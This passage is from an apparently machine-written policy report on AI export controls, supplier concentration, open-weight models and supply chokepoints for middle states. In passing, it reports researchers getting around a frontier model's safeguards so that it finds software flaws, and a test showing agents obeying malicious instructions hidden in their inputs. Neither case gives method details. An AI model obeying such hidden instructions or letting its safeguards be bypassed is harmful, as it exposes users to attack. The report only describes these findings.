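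By then American companies were competing for Indian customers. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, saw this as an attempt to keep an Indian industry from developing, and C-DAC lost some key engineers to Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray. Another person quoted in *Fray over Cray* feared that Indian laboratories would neglect their own work once they had American machines, and that Washington would then refuse them the latest models again. India's own programme probably helped to open the market, but it was not the only cause, because Washington was loosening computer controls for many countries in the 1990s.

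India could freely import the processors it linked together to build its PARAM supercomputer. A government trying the same approach with AI would have a harder time, because current American controls also cover smaller chips with enough performance per square millimetre. That rules out many of the parts a modern PARAM would need.

### American chip rules since 2025

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere. The rule also covered the trained parameters of some closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the rule's aim as giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

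The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy nothing. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country could buy about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips up to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Neutrality did not determine a country's tier. Ireland was in the top tier, while Switzerland and Austria were in the middle with India, Brazil and some NATO members, including Poland and Portugal.

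The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and American partners protested. Middle states escaped the ceilings but lost a published quota they could plan around. Since then Washington has dealt with countries and companies one at a time, as in the Gulf deals.

This change has affected South Korea even though it is an American ally. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China. After Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, both companies obtained a standing exemption for their factories there. The Commerce Department withdrew it at the end of August 2025 (Jie, 2025, *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*). According to a federal notice, the withdrawal would lead to an estimated 1,000 more licence applications a year (Fortune, 2025). TSMC lost a similar waiver for its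 plant in Nanjing.

The exemption ended on 31 December 2025, less than three weeks after South Korea signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica. By then Washington had approved licences for Samsung and SK Hynix to ship chipmaking tools to China in 2026 (The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). The factories kept running, but from 2027 the companies have to apply again every year (SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear*, 2025), which gives Washington a chance to ask for something each time.

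Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in another country. BIS had ruled in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). In May 2026 Crowell & Moring (2026) reported that new guidance required Chinese-owned subsidiaries in any country to get a licence for the chips, but it did not cover rented computing.

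The rule of 19 November extended export controls to rented computing power. It applies when the seller knows that a data centre will serve Chinese-owned companies above a limit that Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's power. That equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of the chips in a modern AI data centre. Sites that share workloads over a network count as one data centre.

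The rule also applies after the sale. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Operators already serving Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Garekar (2026) notes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the broader licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries exempts American buyers, which puts Singapore's own data centres at a disadvantage to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Singapore's operators will have to check who ultimately owns their customers. The Commerce Department also warned that it might impose wider trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which extends the threat from companies to governments.

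Singapore's ministries responded much as the Swiss had. They said they did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, and began talks with Washington about how it would apply the rule. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). But Singapore complained that American investigators had given it little help with its own inquiries into diverted servers.

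Meanwhile Washington has relaxed one control on China itself. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, the bureau no longer presumes that it will refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to Chinese buyers. It now reviews applications case by case, with conditions that include testing in the United States and checks on customers (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A Singaporean company and a Chinese one may therefore both be waiting for licences for the same chip, though the Chinese one faces stricter conditions.

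### China's draft controls

China has begun to build its own export controls. In October 2025 it claimed jurisdiction over foreign products containing small amounts of its rare earths, though it suspended that rule a month later. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26.

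Under China's draft rules, an AI model would need an export licence if it met any one of several tests, which Rong Zhihui explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*. The tests include using at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, having at least 2 trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Chan (2026) points out in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are over the parameter threshold, although the draft does not name either.

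Foreign users would keep much of their current access. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including released open-weight models. It also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would apply when a Chinese company installs an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, licenses the technology abroad or sells itself to a foreign owner.

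Beijing had already stopped one such sale, even though the company had moved to Singapore. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff there in the summer of 2025, and that December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Rong recounts that Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Manus confirmed in August that it was independent again.

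Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. So far, Beijing has used this process to allow model exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, which let them release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

American and Chinese controls together leave a middle state with one fairly easy way to run strong Chinese models on American chips, which is to download open-weight models. If a Chinese company runs its own model in a Malaysian data centre, the operator may need an American licence, and a Chinese developer may need a Chinese licence to let a Malaysian company install an unpublished model. A Malaysian company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it for local customers on chips it already has needs neither licence. This will work only while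 Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, and registration gives Beijing a way to slow publication.

### What neutral status has been worth

Neutrality has never exempted a country from controls on American technology. The European neutrals gained some say in how they complied, including the right to refuse formal membership and foreign inspectors. In AI, a country's declared position has been a poor predictor of whether its companies need a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips.

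| State | Position | Licence needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Permanent neutral | No |
| India | Non-Aligned Movement, Pax Silica | No |
| South Korea | US treaty ally, Pax Silica | No, but yearly licences for equipment sent to its factories in China |
| Thailand | US treaty ally | Yes |
| Singapore | Founding signatory of Pax Silica | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Pax Silica | Not for the government, G42 and Core42 |
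| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica and WAICO | Yes |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia | WAICO | Yes |

Exporters need a licence for Thailand, an American ally, but not for India, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement. BIS said it added the five new countries because of the risk of diversion to China. That risk depends more on a country's ports, its data centres and how closely its government monitors them than on the government's alignment.

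*Brokerage in the Black Box* suggests that export controls encourage states to delay commitments so they keep access to more than one supplier. Delay helps a government choosing between AI models or sets of rules, but it does little for one that needs chips, because Washington can change the terms while the government waits, as it did for Malaysia and Indonesia.

The European neutrals did better by writing their own controls, which earned them lighter treatment, though only after more than thirty years. Singapore has the best chance of doing the same quickly, because it has capable regulators and is already investigating suspected diversion. It seems more likely than not that controls on its companies will be eased somewhat by the end of 2027. In return, Singapore would have to police Chinese customers on Washington's behalf, and Beijing could now respond by withholding export licences of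 its own.

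## Dependence on a few AI firms

The Soviet Union supplied both the credit and the engineers for the Aswan dam, and it wanted Egypt's friendship in return. A ministry that wants frontier AI today signs a contract with a company, usually Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which mainly wants a paying customer. The company's home government can still forbid the delivery. A middle state therefore has to deal with both the seller and its government, which may want different things.

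### How few suppliers there are

Almost all of the world's AI computing power comes from chips made by one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Everyone else, including Elon Musk's xAI and the smaller American cloud companies, owned about a quarter.

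Counting by location gives the larger of the two estimates of China's share, 15 per cent. The estimates cover different dates and different sets of machines, so neither is a precise measure of China's position. In Epoch AI's count by location for May 2025, countries other than the United States and China had roughly a tenth between them. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

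A country does not necessarily control the data centres on its soil. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford University, distinguishes between the location of the machines, the nationality of the cloud company and the origin of the chips. A server in Johor, Malaysia, can belong to Microsoft and run on Nvidia processors. Oxford researchers counted only 32 countries with AI-specialised data centres in 2025, and found that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of those that outside customers could use.

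Google owns around 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, more than any other single owner, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three-quarters of Google's compute runs on chips it designed itself, while the other four big owners rely mostly on Nvidia. A buyer worried about relying on Nvidia can rent from Google, but would still depend on TSMC and be subject to American law.

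Ordinary cloud computing is almost as concentrated. The market research company Synergy estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites official figures that the EU depends on foreign countries for 70 per cent of its cloud computing.

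Frontier models are the most concentrated of all. Companies make more than 90 per cent of notable models, so universities and public laboratories are no longer an alternative source. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The chart covers only models whose training compute has been estimated, but a large model from a third country would be hard to miss.

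### Three suppliers under one government

A cautious ministry might sign contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm has a 0.2 chance of failing to supply it in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. But if the only likely cause of failure is a US government order that covers all three, that chance is 0.2, the same as with a single contract.

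The real risk probably lies between these cases, because companies also fail for their own reasons, such as outages, bankruptcy or a dispute with one customer. Let *g* be the chance of a government order that stops all three companies, and *a* the chance that a company fails for its own reasons. All three then fail with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)*a*³. In the table, each company's total risk stays at 0.2, and only the part that comes from Washington changes.

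| Chance of an order that stops all three | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 |

Even when only a quarter of the risk comes from the government, the ministry is nearly seven times as likely to lose every supplier as it would be if the suppliers were independent. More American contracts barely help: when *g* is 0.10, a fourth lowers the chance of total failure from 0.101 to 0.100. Adding a supplier that Washington cannot stop instead lowers it to about 0.04, even if that supplier is much less reliable, with a 0.4 chance of failing.

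Few AI suppliers are fully independent of the United States. Mistral is under French jurisdiction, but it relies on Nvidia, so American decisions could still disrupt its service.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the danger of an American order was hypothetical. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. This ability can help attackers as well as defenders, so in April the company gave a preview to only about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing. On 2 June it added about 150 more. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners came from more than 15 countries, and each had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic consulted the US government but selected the partners itself. It was also negotiating access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

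On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

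*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes what it calls the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips, which a customer keeps after delivery, whereas a seller can end access to a model over the internet within hours.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but it also says government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

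Partner governments had no warning and little influence. On 14 June the European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, insisted that Europe was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Britain received no special treatment, although it belongs to the Five Eyes and its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before release.

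Newsday (2026) reported that at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, President Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models but criticised its response as "strictly nationalist". He warned that American companies could lose value if they switched off access at will, and promised more money for French AI. Chancellor Merz of Germany hoped for close coordination with Washington. The summit also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models, and The National (2026) noted that these could be countries or companies.

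Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts published a letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The government's own National Security Agency was among the organisations that had lost access to Mythos.

On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026), all of them American. The same day OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI attributes the limit to a government request and says that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). For the next few days most foreign buyers could get neither company's newest model, Anthropic's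 because of a government order and OpenAI's because of the request.

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to new models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power.

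The public regained access faster than allied agencies did. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after a three-month delay, and without the latest version, 5.1. A source told Techzine that Britain's institute had not received version 5.1 either.

### After the controls ended

After the order ended, companies did not go back to deciding alone who could use their models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models. In October the administration dropped a request that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a report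 in the Telegraph. That request had restricted a close ally's access without a published rule.

The broader framework for releasing models was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A middle state planning its purchases cannot know the conditions until a company tells it that delivery has stopped.

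An 18-day interruption does little harm to a government weighing alignment with Washington, especially when older models keep working. A ministry that also had an OpenAI contract could have used GPT-5.5 throughout, so buying from several American companies does protect against an order aimed at one of them. The episode matters mostly as evidence that Washington is willing to interrupt access again. The US government will probably restrict foreign access to at least one more new model by the end of 2027, because models keep getting better at cyberattack and the administration is now in the habit of reviewing them before release.

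Broad restrictions could return, although the quick reversal can be taken as evidence that such bans are too damaging to repeat. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out that the order could persuade foreign governments and companies not to build on American AI. That risk is real and helps to explain why the restrictions did not last. But it did not prevent the October dispute over British testing, and broad restrictions on the next model could take the form of a quiet request, which attracts less protest.

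### What companies want

Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners shows how much a company decides before any government intervenes. It judged which organisations mattered most by how many people a successful attack on their software could harm, which is not how a Cold War superpower would have decided whom to supply. By Anthropic's standard, a state with little widely used software had a weak claim, however loyal it was to Washington.

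Companies also set prices differently from governments. OpenAI published one price list for GPT-5.6, ranging from $1 to $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and from $6 to $30 per million tokens of output. Large customers may negotiate private discounts, but the list price does not depend on a country's foreign policy. A company places little value on a client's alignment, so it has no reason to bid for it as the two powers did in the earlier auction example. Subsidies on the scale of Bhilai or Aswan would have to come from a government.

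Location is more negotiable, because companies choose sites for their power, land and permits, and a host can offer all three. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI's international programme has included data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. A local data centre brings investment, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order applied to users by nationality and covered every location.

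The companies want foreign customers, and this can help middle states. According to reports cited by Chatham House, lobbying cut the voluntary testing period in the June executive order from 90 days to 30. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the G7 summit, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security. Brussels meanwhile held its own talks with the White House. Published evidence does not show which of these efforts ended the ban, but every foreign user of Fable 5 gained from Anthropic's push to get it back on sale.

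This help has limits. When Anthropic settled its dispute, it promised the American government early access and computing power, and American organisations regained access to Mythos first. A company that needs its home government's permission will put that government ahead of foreign customers. Companies also do not oppose every restriction. Even while objecting to the June directive, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in law.

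In *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026), Lindsay Newman of Chatham House argues that private companies have already taken the seat that middle powers want, noting that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual output. The comparison is misleading, because market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while output covers a single year. Events in June are better evidence about power and point the other way, since the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two best models out of service within a day by sending one letter. Companies have a great deal of discretion, but only within the limits Washington sets.

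### An older market with few sellers

The oil market of the early 1950s is a closer precedent for dependence on a few AI firms than Cold War foreign aid. Seven companies from several Western countries handled most of the oil trade outside the United States and the communist countries. When Iran nationalised the British company's fields in 1951, the others acted together, with their governments' support, refusing to buy the oil and raising production elsewhere. Iran's exports almost stopped until after the coup of 1953.

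In 1957 Iran got 75 per cent of the profits, instead of the usual half, in a deal with ENI, an Italian state company that had little oil of its own and wanted to break into the market. In 1970 Libya won higher prices by pressuring Occidental, a small American company that had hardly any other oil for its European customers. The larger companies soon had to accept similar terms.

Iran and Libya both gained most from a company that needed them more than the market leaders did. Mistral and Canada's Cohere are in roughly that position in AI, because they have less revenue than the leaders and foreign governments are important customers. A middle state could probably get more local control, custom work or shared ownership from them than from OpenAI. The comparison is weaker on quality, since ENI's oil was as good as anyone else's, while Mistral's models are behind the best American ones. Iran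 and Libya also owned the oil, while most AI buyers can offer only money and demand.

### Open weights as the fallback

A state can reduce its dependence on both the seller and the seller's government by downloading an open-weight model. The best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026). The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

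The four-month figure probably makes the fallback look better than it is, for two reasons. It compares models on general tests, while a state may care about one specialised ability, such as finding software flaws. It also cannot fully account for models that a few organisations use before release. Glasswing partners had Mythos from April, and in June Anthropic expected other companies to need another 6 to 12 months to match it. Nextgov reported weeks later that Chinese open models were beginning to show similar cyber abilities, which suggests that Anthropic's estimate may have been too long. Kimi K2.7's success on the flaws in Amazon's report is weaker evidence of this, since Anthropic chose that test to show how easy the flaws were to find.

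An open model that trails the leading model by a fixed time also becomes a worse substitute as AI progress speeds up. Suppose the length of task an AI can finish doubles every four months. A model four months behind can then finish tasks half as long as the leading model can. If the doubling time shortens to two months, a model four months behind can finish tasks only a quarter as long.

Running the model takes chips, so countries would still depend on the United States, though less heavily. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the model with enough memory left to run it. A ministry or hospital could afford one such server, but serving a whole country would take thousands. If Washington banned chip sales, the chips already installed would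 keep running. The national service would grow more slowly and its hardware would age, but the ban would not close it overnight, as the June order closed Fable 5.

Governments can also rent compute. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that much of the world's AI compute was not being used by the top laboratories, though they may take a much larger share within a few years. Most of that capacity belongs to the five American owners, so a government that runs a downloaded Chinese model on rented American servers has changed its model supplier but is still subject to American control. The model is a real fallback only if the government owns at least some of the machines it runs on.

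Chinese developers train their models to satisfy Beijing's rules on political content, and some models refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen killings. Users can retrain the models to answer such questions. The American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained in this way in February 2025, as DeepSeek's permissive licence allowed. Security is harder to verify. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre found that agents using DeepSeek's models were much more likely than agents using American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. As a US agency, the centre had an interest in that result, but anyone can repeat the test on a downloaded model, which is not true of a closed one.

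The most serious weakness is that companies may stop publishing weights. Chinese companies release them partly because foreign customers are wary of sending data to a Chinese service, and Beijing has encouraged the practice. But as models become more expensive to train, companies have more commercial reason to keep their weights private. Alibaba did so with its flagship Qwen3-Max in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote that July that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Chinese officials could use their registration system for exports to turn such caution into policy.

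Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied, so a halt to new releases would weaken the fallback gradually. If the best open model is four months behind when publication ends, and nobody else fills the gap, it will be 16 months behind a year later. Retraining on local data would recover a little of that. A complete halt is unlikely because Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI have also published open weights. But a halt by the Chinese companies alone would probably leave a delay longer than four months.

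Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the worst case for middle powers "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, progress is fast and the frontier premium is large because American laboratories have stopped rivals from copying them, including by distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). Washington then has the means and the motive to ration the best systems. The same conditions make open models a poor replacement, so they would probably fail as a fallback just when access to the best systems is restricted. Open weights are good protection against a short interruption or a quarrel with one company. A middle state facing a lasting American restriction in a period of fast progress would need something that Washington or American companies cannot easily do without.

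## What middle states control in the AI supply chain

Four places outside the two great powers contribute to almost every Nvidia AI processor. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, then packages it with memory that mostly comes from South Korea. Other middle states have money, energy, minerals or customers that AI companies want. How much power any of these places has over Washington depends on how quickly a buyer could replace it and on who can legally order a stoppage. The replacement times below are rough estimates.

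| Asset | Share held | Time to replace | Who can order a stoppage | Reach of US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines (Netherlands) | All | Ten years or more; perhaps 2030 for China | Dutch government | Covers some components; a bill would go further |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips (Taiwan) | About 90 per cent | Four to five years per factory | Taiwan's government | Covers nearly all of them |
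| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | About 80 per cent | Two to three years | South Korean government | Licences for sales to China since December 2024 |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on chips (Japan) | About 90 per cent | One to three years | Japanese government | Mostly left to Japan's own controls |
| State investment funds (Gulf) | Roughly $5 trillion | Months | Ruling families | Washington can block investments in US companies |
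| Mined uranium (Kazakhstan) | About 40 per cent | Several years | Kazakh government | Little |
| Public purchasing (EU) | About €2 trillion a year | No direct substitute | The EU and its members | None, but tariffs are possible |

### The Dutch machines

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and took about two decades to develop. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

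The Dutch government decides which machines ASML may export, but so far it has used that power mainly as Washington wished. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, and in 2023 the government also restricted some older deep ultraviolet models. Members of both parties in the US Congress now want tighter controls. In April 2026 they introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If allies did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

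China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the US bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. By June, Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the bill (NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026)). The Dutch foreign ministry calls such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". If the bill passes, the Netherlands will probably match most of its limits within the 150 days it allows, so that it can at least issue the licences itself.

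The Dutch would find it much harder to use the machines as leverage against the United States. Most go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Dutch would have to cut off those countries too. The machines already there would keep printing chips as long as the factories had spare parts, and American companies might not notice a shortage for a year.

### Chips, memory and chemicals

A stoppage in Taiwan would have a faster effect. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so a replacement factory takes more than four years even with American subsidies. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China. In September 2025 its government restricted chip exports to a weaker target, South Africa, which had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria. It suspended the restrictions within days. In January 2026 it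 agreed that Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. This investment will gradually reduce American dependence on the island.

SK Hynix and Samsung make about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. If South Korea cut off exports, Micron could probably replace much of the lost supply within three years, but AI chip production would fall sharply in the meantime. Seoul has never threatened a cutoff. In October 2025 Nvidia promised the South Korean government and four companies more than 260,000 processors, and its need for Korean memory may have helped secure the deal. But the buyers were paying customers, so the deal is weak evidence of leverage.

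### Money, minerals and markets

Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund in Anthropic. That money is replaceable. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and they can pay for most of it from profits and borrowing. Gulf energy is harder to replace because connecting a large data centre to the American grid can take years. But for now, the Gulf has so few working AI data centres that closing them would have little effect.

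Middle states mine many minerals, but China refines most of those that chipmakers worry about, including nearly all the gallium. Chipmakers can also replace suppliers of a minor input quickly. Before 2022, Ukrainian plants purified about half of the neon used in chipmaking lasers. The Russian invasion shut the main plants and prices rose sharply, but chipmakers drew on stocks and found other suppliers.

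A large market gives a government a different kind of leverage, because it can stop its own purchases without anyone's permission. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. Italy got what it asked for, probably because its demands were specific and easy to meet.

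### The oil embargo of 1973 and 1974

The best-known attempt to use a supply chokepoint began on 17 October 1973, eleven days into a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production by at least 5 per cent a month until Israel left the land it had occupied in 1967 and the Palestinians regained their rights. Within days President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in emergency aid for Israel, and the Arab exporters stopped shipments to the United States. They also cut off the Netherlands, which they considered pro-Israeli.

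The cut peaked in December 1973, when it removed about 9 per cent of the oil available outside the communist countries. European governments and Japan had already responded with statements. On 6 November the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation, and Japan did the same on 22 November. The exporters then spared most of them further cuts. Washington arranged a limited Israeli withdrawal from the Suez Canal in January 1974. When the exporters lifted the embargo on the United States on 18 March, Israel still held nearly all the land it had taken in 1967.

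The embargo also failed to single out its targets. Companies sent non-Arab oil to the countries under embargo and Arab oil elsewhere, so the shortage spread fairly evenly. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (2004), by the historians Duco Hellema, Cees Wiebes and Toby Witte, found that the Dutch had hardly gone short of oil.

The exporters gained far more from the price, which rose from about $3 a barrel before the war to $11.65 in January 1974. Saudi Arabia's oil revenue grew about fivefold in a year. But importers began to adapt at once. Sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency in November 1974 and agreed to hold emergency stocks. The United States created an oil reserve and fuel-economy standards in 1975, and France went on to build enough nuclear reactors to supply most of its electricity. After a second price shock in 1979, these measures and new oil from Alaska and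 the North Sea cut the share of world output held by the exporters' cartel, OPEC, from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985, and the price collapsed in 1986.

A stoppage in AI would differ from the Arab oil embargo. Other oilfields replaced Arab oil, but no other company can supply a substitute for ASML's machines, so the target could not escape by rerouting deliveries. However, countries burn oil every day, while installed chips would keep running under a chip embargo.

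### When a threat pays

In July 2019, Japan threatened South Korea's supply of chip materials during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. It tightened licensing for three chemicals that Korean chip and display makers needed. Production never stopped. Korean companies developed local sources, and imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths in two years. Japanese companies kept most of the market for advanced photoresist, which is much harder to copy. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the victims from a Korean fund. He had other reasons to improve relations, so it is hard to attribute his offer to the controls.

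China got more from its rare-earth controls of October 2025. Within three weeks, the United States agreed to suspend a new rule that extended its export blacklists to listed companies' subsidiaries, and China suspended the controls. China could withstand American retaliation better than any middle state, and it was asking the United States to give up a rule only a month old. But the controls also made buyers more determined to find other suppliers, and the United States launched Pax Silica six weeks later.

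A hypothetical example shows why the size of the demand matters so much. Suppose a supplier's position earns it an extra profit of 1 a month and would last ten years if it made no threats. If it makes a threat, the buyer will build a substitute in two years, whether or not it gives in, so the supplier will lose eight years of profit, or 96. A stoppage would cost the buyer 10 a month, and the buyer thinks the supplier could keep one up for six months, so it will concede anything that costs it less than 60. The threat is worth making only if the supplier wants something worth more than 96 to itself that the buyer can give up for less than 60.

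Israeli withdrawal failed this test in 1973 because Washington could not deliver it quickly on acceptable terms. Access to a frontier model might pass, because the United States gives up little by letting one more allied agency use Mythos, while the agency may have no equally good way to find flaws in its hospitals' software.

If the buyer is already building a substitute that will be ready in five years anyway, a threat costs the supplier only three years of profit, or 36. Taiwan and South Korea are closer to this case than the Netherlands is, since the United States is subsidizing new factories. They have more reason to use their leverage soon, though both depend on American protection, which the example leaves out.

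A supplier can avoid most of these costs by asking for access as part of an ordinary deal, without mentioning a stoppage. No middle state is likely to openly withhold chips, memory or machines from the United States before the end of 2027.

### Build, buy or hold a chokepoint

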